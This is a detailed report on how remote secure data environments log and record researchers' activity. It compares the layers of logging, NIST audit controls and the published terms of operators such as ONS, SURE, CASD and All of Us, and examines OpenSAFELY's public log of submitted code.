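# Session recording and activity logging of researchers in remote secure data environments

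## Remote secure data environments and the records they can keep

A secure data environment is a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot download. Health services, universities and statistical agencies run these systems for records too sensitive to hand out, such as hospital admissions or tax returns. They are also called trusted research environments, data enclaves and safe havens. Many let researchers work from an office or home while the data stay on a server elsewhere, and many keep a record of what researchers do there. That record may range from a list of logins to a continuous screen recording. Its contents matter to the people whose data are on the server and to the researchers being observed. They may also matter to AI developers, who could use the same arrangement to let outsiders study a model's weights (the numbers that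 a trained model consists of) without giving them a copy.

*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 operators from 19 providers and gives a typical case. A researcher receives a table with the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. She may publish the finding that people over 60 on a certain drug were less likely to be admitted to hospital with heart problems, but the details of individual people stay inside the environment.

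Removing identifying details so that a file can be released often ruins the data for research. *Using a Remote Access Data Enclave for Data Dissemination* (Lane and Shipp, 2007) describes how statistical agencies round incomes in their public files, or replace every income above a ceiling with a single code, which makes the files useless for studying the very rich. Audio, video and map-referenced data lose value in the same way. Agencies therefore set up secure rooms that researchers had to travel to, and at the US Census Bureau, getting into one often took 6 to 12 months or longer. Lane and Shipp were working on a remote alternative at NORC, a research organisation in Chicago. They reported that the heads of statistical agencies hesitated because it was hard to guarantee that a researcher out of sight would protect the data, and hard to assure the people in the data of it. Activity records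 are one response to that concern.

### Two ways to work at a distance

With a remote desktop, the researcher uses a window on her own machine to operate a computer inside the environment. That computer sends her images of its screen and receives her mouse movements and key presses. Kavianpour and colleagues found this to be the usual form, mostly with a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the others) for each user. Operators block the internet and disable copying to the researcher's own clipboard, so that files can leave only through a checked channel.

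In *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*, a handbook chapter on the technology as of 2020, Shen and Vilhuber judge that remote access keeps most of the security of a guarded room, except control over the room the researcher works in. Someone can look over the researcher's shoulder, or she can share her password. Some data owners, the bodies legally responsible for a dataset, therefore require researchers to work from a particular office, or else supply them with a thin client, a basic terminal that typically has no storage of its own.

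With a remote job server, researchers never see the records. They submit code, which in some systems they write using a test file with the same columns but invented values. The data holder runs the code and checks the results before returning them. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health records, works this way. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement at SafeInsights, an education research hub, where the organisation that holds the student data reviews the code before running it and the aggregate results before releasing them. This gives the data holder a great deal of control but makes exploration slow, since every new idea needs another submission. Hidden values can still be exposed through what Shen and Vilhuber call query attacks, in which someone sends overlapping requests and works out a value from the differences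 between the results.

The code submitted to a job server is a complete record of what the researcher requested from the data. On a remote desktop, however, much of the work involves looking at data and operating programs by hand, and the operator needs extra software to record it.

Many operators justify their controls, logging included, by the Five Safes, a framework that began in 2003 as a way to give researchers access to detailed records at Britain's Office for National Statistics. An operator using it considers five things: whether the project is appropriate, whether the people can be trusted, whether the setting limits unauthorised use and mistakes, how much the data themselves could disclose, and whether the outputs could identify anyone. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) places compliance monitoring and automated auditing under settings, along with firewalls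 and passwords. *SAFE Setting Principles*, from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data research, also puts the collection and review of logs there. The framework lets a data owner relax one control and tighten another, so an operator who no longer requires researchers to work in a guarded room may rely more on the log.

### The layers of record

The outermost layer is the login, where the gateway records the account, the time, the network address and whether the attempt succeeded. *White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data* (Bishop, Broeder and colleagues, 2022) includes in its minimum requirements the length and state of each session and the times at which applications start and end. Such entries are small and easy to search, and a connection from an unexpected country stands out. SATRE, a British specification for trusted research environments, requires a unique logon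 for every user that operators can trace across the whole system. Sharing a password is therefore a clear breach of the rules, but the log does not reveal it because the entries identify an account rather than the person using it.

The operating system can log each time an account opens a file or tries to. An investigator can then tell that a given account opened the admissions file at 10:05, but not whether the user read one row or all 5,000, because opening the file is a single event. If a database also logs the criteria of each query, the investigator can distinguish a search for one birth date in one postcode from a request for national averages.

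Records of commands and code are the closest to a laboratory notebook. A command shell can keep a history, statistical programs such as Stata and R can save the instructions they receive, and the operating system can record each program that starts. Someone else can use the saved script to rerun the analysis and compare it with the approved project. Some of the operators who spoke to Kavianpour and colleagues had gaps in their audit trails that made it impossible to see what researchers had done and hard to spot a study that had drifted from its original goal. Even a good command log misses work done with the mouse, such as opening the data in a viewer and scrolling through it. If the operator collects only program starts, the log may show only that R ran for forty minutes.

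A keystroke log captures every key press, including text that the user deleted before running it. SIMP's *Session Audit*, the documentation of an open-source toolkit for securing Linux servers, describes two tools for text terminals: tlog, which captures whole sessions for later replay, and pam_tty_audit, which captures keystrokes. Neither records what the user types while the terminal hides it, as it does at a password prompt. The documentation warns that the logs will still contain sensitive details; for example, they record a password typed at the wrong prompt. Graphical desktops need other software, and their raw keystrokes are hard to interpret without seeing the screen. Forty presses of the down arrow could mean that the user scrolled through forty patient records or through a menu.

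A remote desktop server already sends images of the screen to the researcher, so software on the server or the gateway can store them as video. Video is the only layer that shows what was on the researcher's screen, but it is also the most awkward to keep. The recording contains the confidential records, so it needs the same protection as they do, and someone must watch it or software must interpret it. Video does not capture programs that run in the background without a window.

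If a researcher photographs the screen with a phone, no layer of logging records it. Kavianpour and colleagues found one environment that used session recordings to help detect misuse and could monitor keystrokes within the environment. Another had a monitoring program that could detect a screenshot tool on the researcher's own laptop. Other operators named screen capture as a gap and thought it would be difficult to detect. Bishop and colleagues mention the old remedy of a room where researchers may not bring a phone or camera.

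The last layer of records covers only exports through the official route. To take out a table or chart, the researcher submits a file, and staff check it for anything that could identify a person. A common rule is that no cell of a table may describe fewer than five people. The system can log who made the request, when and from what address, the file's name and size, and the decision. Thirteen of the 19 providers also keep a copy of the export, which is far more useful than a log entry because some leaks can be found only by comparing releases. Kavianpour and colleagues describe two releases, one on 26 patients and a later one on 27. Each is acceptable alone, but comparing them discloses something about the additional patient. A copy also preserves anything the checker overlooked, such as records hidden in white text or in an AI model's parameters, though someone still has to think to look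 for it.

### Event logging and session audit

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the main American catalogue of security controls, separates most of these layers into two groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as a numbered list from which organisations select. Control AU-2, event logging, defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a system". It requires an organisation to choose which types of event it will log and to explain why those would be enough to investigate an incident afterwards. Control AU-3 requires each entry to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved.

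AU-14, session audit, requires that chosen users be able to record, view, hear or log the content of a session in chosen circumstances. NIST gives keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers as examples, and treats session audit as an addition to event logging (AU-2). Logins, file openings and export requests therefore fall under AU-2, and keystrokes and video under AU-14. Commands can fall under either control, since the start of a program is an event and a full terminal transcript is content.

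NIST warns about privacy under both controls. Under AU-2, it observes that an audit trail can reveal personal information, especially if the logging tracks patterns or times of use. Even a plain login log shows who works at two in the morning. The warning under AU-14 is stronger. Organisations are to consider what session auditing can reveal about individuals and how to reduce that risk, and to consult legal counsel, civil liberties officials and privacy officials. NIST also expects them to activate session auditing only in well-defined situations, such as when a specific individual is under suspicion. The reason it gives for this limit is the load on systems and networks rather than privacy. For the same reason, NIST accepts that an organisation able to log every file access may do so only in specific circumstances, so there may be no file-access records for an ordinary day either.

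This text is still current. NIST's August 2025 release changed only the cross-references of AU-2 and left AU-14 unchanged. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, reproduces the catalogue as of May 2026 and marks which controls belong to its three baselines, the standard sets for different levels of risk. All three include AU-2, but none includes AU-14. An environment that records every session of every researcher therefore goes well beyond what NIST treats as normal. But a recording that begins on suspicion misses the behaviour that prompted it, so an operator who wants to capture that behaviour has to record people who have done nothing wrong.

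### What a record is for

An operator may want a record to prevent, deter, detect or reconstruct misuse. These purposes require such different records that a record that serves one can be useless for another.

A log can prevent harm only if a person or system checks entries as they arrive and can intervene before the harm is complete. Kavianpour and colleagues therefore recommend real-time alerts so that staff can block access. The output gate prevents harm more simply, by holding each file for a decision on its release. Neither measure can stop a researcher from glancing at a neighbour's diagnosis, because the glance is over before any alert could sound.

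Recording deters researchers only if they know about it and expect consequences. It could deter them even if nobody ever opened the files, at least until they found that out. Deterrence does little to prevent honest mistakes. It also has less effect on an intruder with a stolen password, because the log will show someone else's name.

For detection, a person or a program has to go through the record without knowing what is in it, so volume is a problem. Software can sort a year of logins in seconds, but a year of screen video from a few hundred researchers is more than any team will watch. Reconstruction starts from a known incident and works backwards to establish which account and files were involved and how many people's records were affected. The investigator already knows where to look, so volume matters less, but the record must be complete and the operator must have kept it long enough.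 Video that nobody would have searched for detection can be the best evidence for reconstruction. NIST ties both AU-2 and its rule on retention to such after-the-fact investigations.

### One session, layer by layer

In this example, the same table of 5,000 patients is on a remote desktop with every layer running. An analyst opens the file, runs a regression of hospital admission on age and medication, scrolls through individual records in a data viewer for ten minutes, and asks to export a summary table.

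| Layer | Opens the file | Runs the regression | Scrolls through records | Requests a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and location | Session active, account and address | Session active | Session active | Session active |
| File access | File name, account, time | Probably nothing new | Probably nothing new | A new file with the table |
| Commands and code | The command that loads the data | The full regression command | At most, the start of the viewer | The command that built the table |
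| Keystrokes | The file name, if typed | The command, typing errors included | Arrow keys, or nothing if the analyst used the mouse | The text of the request |
| Screen video | The file opening | The command and its results | Every row that crossed the screen | The table and the request form |
| Output gate | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Requester, time, decision, perhaps a copy |

The scrolling is the step most likely to expose a particular patient, and only the video records it in a useful form. The other records would look like an ordinary morning's work. Even the video doesn't establish why the analyst was scrolling. Analysts scroll through rows for good reasons, such as finding a patient whose age someone entered as 212, and a video of that search would look much like one of a search for a neighbour. If the analyst had instead typed a filter for one birth year and one postcode, the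 command log would contain a single suspicious line, which would be far easier to find than ten minutes of scrolling on video.

The third column does not apply to a remote job server, because the analyst has no viewer in which to scroll through the data. The server would hold the submitted code, the time of the run and the results. Anyone reading the code could see an attempt to print individual rows, and those rows would have to pass the output check before reaching the analyst.

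## What services say they record about researchers

Outsiders can rarely inspect the logging software of a secure data environment, but many operators publish a privacy notice, a user guide or terms of use. Readers can learn from these which kinds of records the operator says it keeps, and sometimes who may look at them and for how long.

Such a document is good evidence of what the operator has told its researchers and what it has reserved the right to do, but poor evidence of what it does day to day. A university that says it "may monitor" its users keeps to its terms whether its staff read the logs daily or never. A statement that the operator logs access commits it to more, though outsiders still have to take it on trust. It is harder to interpret a document that doesn't mention recording. An operator that records sessions has a reason to say so, because users can't be deterred by recording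 they don't know about. It also has a reason to withhold the details, because a full list of what it logs would show a dishonest user what it misses.

### Routine recording, or recording on suspicion

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets researchers analyse detailed records through a remote desktop called DataLab. In its *DataLab user privacy notice* (2023), the Bureau warns that activity "may be recorded, monitored and investigated should any misuse be detected" by an outside monitoring provider. The Bureau names Okta, which handles logins, but not the monitoring provider.

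The sentence is ambiguous. If the condition about misuse applies to the whole list, the Bureau records nobody until the provider has detected misuse. If it applies only to the last item, the Bureau may record and monitor everyone, and investigate when the provider finds misuse. The rest of the notice does not resolve this. On either reading, the provider needs some form of observation to detect misuse in the first place. This could be an event log, with recording starting after an alert, which is roughly how NIST expects organisations to use session audit. It is also unclear whether a "recording" here means a video of the screen, a keystroke log or a text record of events.

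The Australian Bureau of Statistics runs security monitoring around the clock and uses Microsoft Defender to protect the storage account against malicious or unusual activity, according to *DataLab Access* (2022). Such a tool could detect an odd pattern of file access but not an analyst scrolling through records on screen.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics may use recordings for assessment, investigation and enforcement. Under its *Undertakings and Conditions of use*, researchers accept that the Bureau may audit their use of DataLab and agree to cooperate with any audit or investigation. If the Bureau suspects a breach, it can suspend the researcher immediately and may later suspend or terminate access for the researcher's whole organisation. Breaking a signed undertaking is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine (A$39,600 at November 2024 rates) or both, so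 a recording could be used as evidence in a prosecution.

The Sax Institute, which runs an Australian environment for health data called SURE, distinguishes more clearly between routine and optional logging. Its undated page *SURE provides a uniquely simple and secure solution* states that the Institute logs each user's access, and logs file access and keystrokes on request. The page does not identify who may make that request. Data custodians, as Australians call data owners, probably can, since they can also ask to see the log of the gateway through which all files enter and leave. File-access logging seems to have been added later, because the Population Health Research Network's *SURE*, a summary of a completed upgrade, lists it as an added security measure.

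With only the logging that the Institute provides to everyone, the analyst who spent ten minutes scrolling through patient records would leave a record of her login and her export request, but nothing in between. If the custodian had asked for both optional extras, the logs would also show that she opened the file and perhaps that she pressed the down arrow many times. The page does not list screen video as an option. Two researchers at SURE may also work under quite different levels of logging, depending on what someone requested for their projects, and neither could tell from the public page which level applied.

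### "Continuous monitoring" in Britain

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) says its Secure Research Service had 868 current projects in July 2026. On its access page, the ONS tells researchers that the service is "continuously monitored" and that every access route is subject to "continuous compliance monitoring". It does not define either phrase or disclose what it records, how long it keeps the records or who reads them.

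In cloud security, "continuous monitoring" often means repeated checks on the system's own defences. *Enclave Evolution*, NORC's article for the twentieth anniversary of its Data Enclave, uses the term this way when describing the FedRAMP scheme. ONS could mean these checks, software that checks each connection against the access rules, or a record of what each researcher does once inside.

For the most restricted datasets, researchers must go to an ONS safe room or to a secure room elsewhere, such as a SafePod (a small self-contained room, usually at a university). For the least restricted, they may work from home if their organisation has the right agreement with ONS. They must use a device approved by their organisation, connect through its virtual private network (VPN) and stay at their registered home address. They may not connect from outside the UK, and may use a phone only to receive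 login codes.

A login log would be good for detecting a direct connection from abroad. It would be less useful for confirming the home address, because traffic through a university's VPN normally appears to come from the university. "Compliance monitoring" of access routes most naturally means that ONS checks connections automatically, but this is an inference. The access page neither suggests nor rules out that ONS records researchers' screens.

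Other organisations keep some of the records of who uses the ONS service. The University of Surrey's *Security and Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2021) covers two rooms in its School of Economics. Researchers book a room in a shared spreadsheet, collect the key from a safe box and, within 24 hours of finishing, enter the times they actually arrived and left. Anyone who fails to do this three times loses access for a week. Unlike a login log, the spreadsheet links a named person to a room, but researchers fill it in themselves.

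*UKDS SecureLab* (2023), the UK Data Service's guide to applying for data that do not come from ONS, describes how to set up a connection to the SecureLab remote environment in more detail than what happens during a session. Applicants send screenshots showing the internet address and network settings of their office computer, and technical staff check the device. The guide lists the main contents of the user agreement as training, passwords and other security duties, penalties, the release of outputs, and citation. It does not list recording or monitoring, but the agreement itself may still allow them, since a list of headings can leave out a clause.

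The guide also describes a temporary scheme for working from home, introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. A researcher connects to her office computer and from there to SecureLab. SecureLab would record the office computer's address whether she was at home or in the office, so its connection log would not reliably show where she was working. The service relies on a declaration that she submits online. It also asks her to keep screenshots as proof that both computers have current security updates and antivirus software, so she holds part of the evidence about a session from home.

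### Queries and exports

Operators are more specific about requests for data and files that leave the environment. Approved researchers analyse data from All of Us, a large American health study, on a platform called the Researcher Workbench. The All of Us Research Program's *Code of Conduct* (2026) requires each user to initial a statement that their work "will be logged and monitored to ensure compliance". The statement also covers any outside data, software or tools they bring in.

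According to an undated draft privacy statement, the All of Us Research Program may collect the database queries that researchers run and information about the files they upload or download. It may keep these logs indefinitely for audit and share them with groups inside the programme that oversee data use or deal with violations. It keeps data on browsing patterns for up to 30 days. Vanderbilt University Medical Center holds the information and is legally responsible for it. Researchers can close their accounts, but the programme will not delete the logs because it may need them to investigate a breach.

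All of Us also publishes each researcher's name, affiliation and research purpose on its website, so that participants can see who is using their data. This information stays up after the researcher has left. Under the code of conduct, the programme may also put the names of people who break the rules on a public list.

In the user agreement attached to its *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022), Statistics Denmark commits to logging every transfer of results out of its research machines. Its software scans each file for data about individuals and warns the researcher before the file leaves. The agency kept similar records two decades earlier, according to a description published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2003). Its system at that time emailed results to researchers every five minutes. Statistics Denmark logged all the emails, and its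 research unit checked them.

Neither the 2022 rules nor Statistics Denmark's current web page, *Rules for working with microdata*, mentions screen recording or keystroke logging. The only log the agency announces covers exports, so it makes sense that both documents rely heavily on researchers reporting themselves. Someone who photographs the screen or lends out a password has to tell the agency, which asks on the web page for the date and time. The agency treats prompt reporting as a mitigating circumstance.

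CASD, the French centre for secure access to confidential data, keeps the files that researchers export. Its *Guide utilisateur* (2026) describes two folders in which the centre stores everything researchers have asked to export. Researchers cannot open either folder, and the centre gives traceability as the reason. Staff normally examine files before releasing them. Some data owners also permit automatic exports, for which software checks properties such as size and frequency, and nobody reads the contents before release. The data owner may inspect these exports afterwards, which would not be possible with only a record of file names and times.

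CASD also has an unusually strong login. Researchers use a terminal that the centre supplies, with a personal chip card and a fingerprint reader. A colleague could not get in with a borrowed card alone, so the login log is good evidence of who opened the session. Session length is a poor measure of time at the desk, though, because if a researcher takes out her card while a calculation is running, the session stays open on the server until she comes back.

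### Long lists of duties, little about logging

ICPSR, a large archive of social science data at the University of Michigan, lists sixteen security duties for users of its Virtual Data Enclave in its *VDE Data Security Plan*. The duties include setting the screen to lock after three minutes of inactivity, keeping the office door closed while logged in and copying nothing down by hand, but none mentions session recording. ICPSR's *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022) says that each login creates a new virtual machine and that staff review all output, but it does not mention logging what researchers do. It does mention strict auditing when ICPSR staff move files out of the separate environment where they prepare data.

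According to the same procedures, ICPSR's agreement with the organisation that deposits the data obliges ICPSR to monitor and enforce the terms that researchers have signed. This might involve watching what happens in the enclave, or only following up on annual reports and expired ethics approvals, which the procedures do describe. A depositor could easily assume that it includes watching the enclave.

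The University of Michigan runs another enclave, with blunter terms, for the Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS). Under IRIS's *VDE Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the university "may monitor" use to assess compliance, and users must allow access to the working materials in their home folders. The university may report a breach to the user's employer. It promises not to share users' personal information or stored data with outsiders, except in cases such as legal demands, emergencies and enforcement of its agreements. CASD tells researchers that their activity and files are their exclusive property and that professional secrecy binds its staff, which gives researchers a stated claim to confidentiality if staff open their folders. Neither set of terms says how often staff do so.

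NORC's enclave, the remote alternative that Lane and Shipp described in its early days, has since served more than 1,000 researchers and 100 clients. Its terms may differ between clients, so one client's guide can't be taken to describe the whole system. ERDC's *User Training Guide* (2026) is for researchers using the records of Washington State's Education Research and Data Center. Its privacy statement covers the people in the data, mostly students and workers, and does not mention what the enclave logs about researchers. Users may not capture the screen from their own machine. To show the helpdesk an error, they take a screenshot inside the enclave and leave it there for staff to find. To take out results, they submit a request through a portal that keeps a history of requests, and ERDC decides whether to approve it. A NORC brochure describes the flow of information in and out of the enclave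 as "strictly controlled and monitored", which also suggests a focus on what leaves the enclave.

NORC delivers its desktops through Citrix, a commercial remote-access system. Citrix's *Enregistrement de session 2305* (2023) describes software that records sessions and catalogues and archives them for playback. Administrators can write policies that start a recording automatically. A Citrix customer could therefore record every session, or only those that meet some condition, without developing anything new. NORC does not disclose whether it records sessions.

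### The terms side by side

"Undisclosed" in this table means that the documents discussed above do not address the point. A contract that users sign separately might.

| Service | What it records | Default or on request | Stated purpose | Retention | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataLab, Australia | "Activity"; form of recording undisclosed | Unclear whether routine or after suspicion | Assessment, investigation, enforcement | Personal information until no longer needed; no fixed period | Undisclosed; an unnamed outside provider has some monitoring role |
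| SURE, Australia | Logins, gateway activity, file access, keystrokes | Logins and gateway by default; the rest on request | "Future reference" for gateway records; otherwise undisclosed | Archive of gateway records; period undisclosed | Data owners can request gateway records; otherwise undisclosed |
| ONS Secure Research Service, UK | Undisclosed | "Continuous" monitoring | Compliance and security | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
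| SecureLab, UK | Device and network details at set-up; session logging undisclosed | Default at set-up | Technical checks | Undisclosed | Technical staff for set-up details; otherwise undisclosed |
| NORC enclave for Washington State, US | Export requests; session logging undisclosed | Default for exports | Review before release | Undisclosed | State centre's reviewers and NORC |
| ICPSR Virtual Data Enclave, US | Staff review outputs; session logging undisclosed | Default for output review | Review before release | Undisclosed | ICPSR staff for outputs |
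| IRIS enclave, US | Undisclosed; staff may open home folders | Undisclosed | Assessing compliance | Undisclosed | University of Michigan; outsiders in listed cases |
| CASD, France | Copies of exports; session logging undisclosed | Default for exports | Traceability | Undisclosed | CASD staff; data owners may check automatic exports |
| Statistics Denmark | Transfers out; session logging undisclosed | Default for transfers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for the log |
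| All of Us, US (details from a draft) | Queries, uploads, downloads, browsing patterns | Default | Audit and compliance; browsing data also for security and improvements | Queries and transfers possibly indefinite; browsing up to 30 days | Vanderbilt and groups within the programme |

None of the ten operators plainly tells researchers that it routinely records their screens. DataLab comes closest, but its wording could also describe a service that records only after an alarm goes off. Only SURE mentions keystrokes, as an extra. Screen recording is not necessarily rare, however. Kavianpour and colleagues found an environment that used it to help detect misuse, and most of these terms would allow an operator to do the same, particularly broad ones such as "may monitor".

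Exports are the best documented layer of recording. Confidential data are most likely to leak in bulk through exports, and logging them is the least intrusive form of recording because the researcher has chosen to hand over the file. An operator can also disclose that it logs exports without revealing much, and doing so is unlikely to upset anyone.

The documents give the least detail about retention. Of the ten, only All of Us gives a numerical retention period for any log of researchers' activity, and that period covers only browsing patterns. CASD's *Technical form* sets a retention period, the length of the contract plus the legal limitation periods, but it applies to the details needed to configure an access terminal. An investigator looking into a two-year-old leak could not tell from most of these terms whether the logs would still exist.

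Data owners can fill these gaps more easily than researchers can. At SURE they can ask for the gateway records, and ICPSR is willing to negotiate parts of its agreement with organisations that deposit data. Researchers mostly have to accept the terms as written. The UK Data Service does not accept edited versions of its user agreement, and ICPSR requires applicants to submit the agreement it gives them.

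## Logging submitted code instead of screens in OpenSAFELY

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) does not explain on its access page what its "continuous" monitoring of researchers records. *Better, broader, safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022), a review for the British government, partly answers this, reporting that the ONS service keeps a log of keystrokes and mouse movements, "to be reviewed where concerns are raised". By that account, ONS used the log to reconstruct events after a concern was raised and did not search it routinely. Britain's National Statistician sat on the review's advisory group, so the description was probably accurate at the time, though the service may have changed since.

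The government asked Ben Goldacre, a clinical researcher at Oxford, how to give more people access to health service records while protecting patients' privacy. His report, usually called the Goldacre Review, recommended that the health service stop sending out copies of the records and have researchers analyse them in a small number of secure data environments. It also argued that an operator learns more from researchers' code than from recordings of their desktop activity. Goldacre directs Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, whose OpenSAFELY platform works on that principle, and his co-author Jessica Morley was the institute's policy lead. They disclosed both positions in the review, but they were still comparing remote desktops with their own system.

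### The argument for logging code

According to Goldacre and Morley, misuse is hard to detect on a remote desktop because the researcher points, clicks and types in ordinary programs. An operator can record a video of the researcher's screen, or record keystrokes and mouse movements, which they liken to "trying to store information about a ballet through the footprints left on the stage". They consider these records "only amenable to slow manual review".

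If a researcher has to submit her analysis as a script, the script is the record. A reviewer can read it, search it for a variable, compare it with last week's version or run it again. The operator can also publish it, which would be impossible with a video showing patients' records. Publishing code from a remote desktop is riskier, because the researcher wrote it while looking at real data. For example, she might have typed a patient's exact date of birth into the script to remove a faulty row.

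The operator of a remote desktop can log files, queries and commands, so Goldacre and Morley overstate the contrast when they write that keystrokes, mouse movements and video are "at most" what it can log. Software can search file, query and command logs for a surname or a postcode, as it can with keystrokes, and it has become much better at interpreting video since 2022. Their argument about completeness is stronger, because a researcher on a job server can do nothing to the records without submitting code.

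### How OpenSAFELY runs an analysis

Oxford researchers built OpenSAFELY during the COVID-19 pandemic with NHS England, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and TPP and EMIS, two companies that store the records of general practitioners (GPs). The records stay in the companies' data centres. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), a researcher begins on her own computer by defining the patients and variables she needs in ehrQL, a query language for health records. She then writes the analysis in R, Python or Stata and tests her code on dummy data that OpenSAFELY generates.

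She divides the code into steps called actions and lists them in a pipeline file, where she also names each action's outputs and labels them highly or moderately sensitive. She stores everything on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and selects the actions she wants to run. OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* documentation explains that the server then copies her files into an empty temporary folder, runs the code on the real records, saves the outputs and error logs, and deletes the folder.

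The researcher can never open outputs labelled "highly sensitive", such as a table with one row per patient. She can view the moderately sensitive ones, which should contain only totals and other summaries. According to OpenSAFELY's *Security* page, she views them on a remote desktop, which she connects to through a VPN. OpenSAFELY therefore has a remote desktop too, but it is for looking at results.

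To take a table out, she submits a request through a program called Airlock, explaining why she needs the table and what she has done to prevent it from identifying anyone. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), two members of the OpenSAFELY team review the request independently and can send it back for changes. Once the table is released, she may share it with close collaborators, but she needs NHS England's approval to publish it.

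In February 2025, OpenSAFELY supported 181 projects from 30 organisations and had produced more than a hundred completed outputs, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). The platform covers 55 million patients, according to a University of Oxford job advertisement, *Epidemiologist / Health Data Scientist on OpenSAFELY in the Bennett Institute* (2025).

OpenSAFELY began as a service for research on Covid. Goldacre said in an interview, Digital Health's *GP data is the jewel in the crown of English health data* (2026), that GP data on the whole population were now available for other research too. According to *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice on Clifton Rise Family Practice's website, this wider service is a pilot that runs until March 2027, and the professional bodies for doctors and GPs review all applications. By mid-June 2026, the request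 numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had passed 26,300, and recent projects covered topics such as how GPs record migration and extra details of prescriptions.

### One job in the public log

OpenSAFELY's *Event log* is a public web page that lists job requests. Each entry gives the project, the researcher's name, the number of jobs, the start time and whether the request succeeded, and links to a page of technical details.

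Request 22529 is an ordinary example. OpenSAFELY's public *Job request* page shows that Andrea Schaffer of the Bennett Institute submitted it and that it ran successfully on TPP's server for 27 minutes and 32 seconds. Its number suggests that she submitted it before the end of June 2024, when request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for another institution had reached 23560.

An outsider can also compare the work with its approved purpose. OpenSAFELY's *Project #122* page describes a study of opioid prescribing during the pandemic, prompted partly by reports of rising opioid use among people waiting for procedures. This matches the purpose given on OpenSAFELY's *waiting-list* page for the workspace where Schaffer ran the request, which is to describe people on waiting lists and the opioids they were prescribed.

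The request page also shows the pipeline file, from which Schaffer selected four actions. The descriptions below are based partly on the file names.

| Action | What it produces | Can the researcher view it? |
|---|---|---|
| generate_dataset_full | A dataset of individual patients | No |
| generate_dataset_ortho | A dataset of individual orthopaedic patients | No |
| final_cohort_exclusions | The final study group, and tables of exclusions | Only the tables |
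| frequency_tables_routine | Tables of patients' characteristics and ages | Yes, inside the secure environment |

A short code on the page, a8591b6, identifies the exact version of the program files, which are now public. *Opioid prescribing to people on orthopaedic waiting lists during the covid-19 pandemic* (Higgins, Smith and colleagues, 2025) links to the files and reports the results for 63,850 patients. One in five had waited more than a year for treatment, and long-term opioid use fell only slightly after treatment.

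The log also preserves earlier stages of the work. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for number 22498 shows a longer run of eight actions, with a file of waiting-time figures that was no longer in the pipeline by request 22529. The pipeline in a still earlier request, 20928, has one measure for all opioids and another called "hi_opioid". The later versions separate weak from strong opioids and long-acting from short-acting ones. Researchers often refine their categories like this, but the practice can also hide a search for the most striking result. A reader of the finished article normally cannot see which categories came first.

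An outsider cannot see the figures in the tables or the error logs, which stay in the secure environment. The request page also doesn't show which files Schaffer opened, which she asked to release, or whether the checkers objected. The Bennett Institute keeps an audit record of the exchanges between researchers and checkers, but the page doesn't include it.

A patient who wanted to know what happened to her records would have to understand ehrQL and R to read even the public part. Some requests are also very large. One from the University of Bristol in September 2025 contained 896 jobs. The pipeline file for request 25434 is too large to display on OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page, which directs readers to GitHub instead.

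### What a log of code misses

Submitted code reveals a researcher's motive no better than video does. A researcher who counts the patients with a rare disease in one small area may be studying a local cluster or checking up on a neighbour, and the code could be identical. The project's stated purpose helps a reviewer judge, but a dishonest researcher can write a plausible one. The log does at least preserve the query, so someone can ask the researcher to explain it.

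The sensitivity labels are another possible weakness, because the researcher sets them in a file she submits. If she labelled a small table of individual patients "moderately sensitive", she might be able to read it on the remote desktop. Airlock restricts very large files and certain file types, but the two human checkers examine a file only when she asks to release it. The code and the false label would remain in the log as strong evidence against her, but she would already have seen the records.

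The log of code also doesn't show what a researcher does with results once they appear on her screen, so it cannot reveal a breach of OpenSAFELY's rules on unreleased results. The data access agreement forbids researchers to copy or write down these results, show them to others or share the screen in a video call. Two colleagues may discuss them by phone only if each has logged in separately and is looking at them. The agreement states that activity "may be logged and recorded", including access to data and submitted code, but does not specify whether this includes video of the remote desktop. A researcher who photographed the screen would probably go unnoticed in OpenSAFELY too, though she would usually capture a summary table instead of a patient's record.

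After release, a collaborator could pass a table to a company or quote it misleadingly, and the log of jobs would not change.

A few of the platform's developers also have direct access to records without names or other identifiers. The public log lists job requests, including many that staff submit for internal work. If a developer opened the database directly, without submitting a job, the log would not show it.

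### The case for keeping remote desktops

Goldacre and Morley themselves want remote desktops to remain available. Many analysts find them convenient because they work like an ordinary laptop, and not everyone has the skills to use a system based on scripts. Goldacre and Morley heard from technical teams that had built powerful general-purpose environments for health data, then found that experienced epidemiologists could not use them.

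Operators of remote desktops can also reduce the harm from activity they don't observe. ONS staff prepare a separate dataset for each project, and may simplify some variables or provide only a random sample of the population. Pete Stokes, an ONS director quoted in the review, shared Goldacre's aim that secure environments be able to monitor all analysis, even though ONS mostly offers desktops. An operator can also combine the two designs by using scripts to produce a less detailed dataset, then letting researchers explore it on a desktop.

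Some work, such as marking tumours on scans or reading case histories, requires a person to look at individual records. OpenSAFELY cannot be used for these tasks because, according to Clifton Rise Family Practice, it excludes doctors' written notes, letters and images. The design limits the viewing of patient-level data to a small group of OpenSAFELY's own staff, who sometimes open it to assess quality and fix problems.

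Higgins and colleagues had to use a rule to clean their data. They suspected that some extremely long waits were errors, so they excluded everyone whose wait was above the 99.9th centile, two and a half years. With a remote desktop, they could have opened the records with the longest waits and looked for obvious typing mistakes. This might have kept a few genuine cases in the data, but it would have exposed individual patients' histories.

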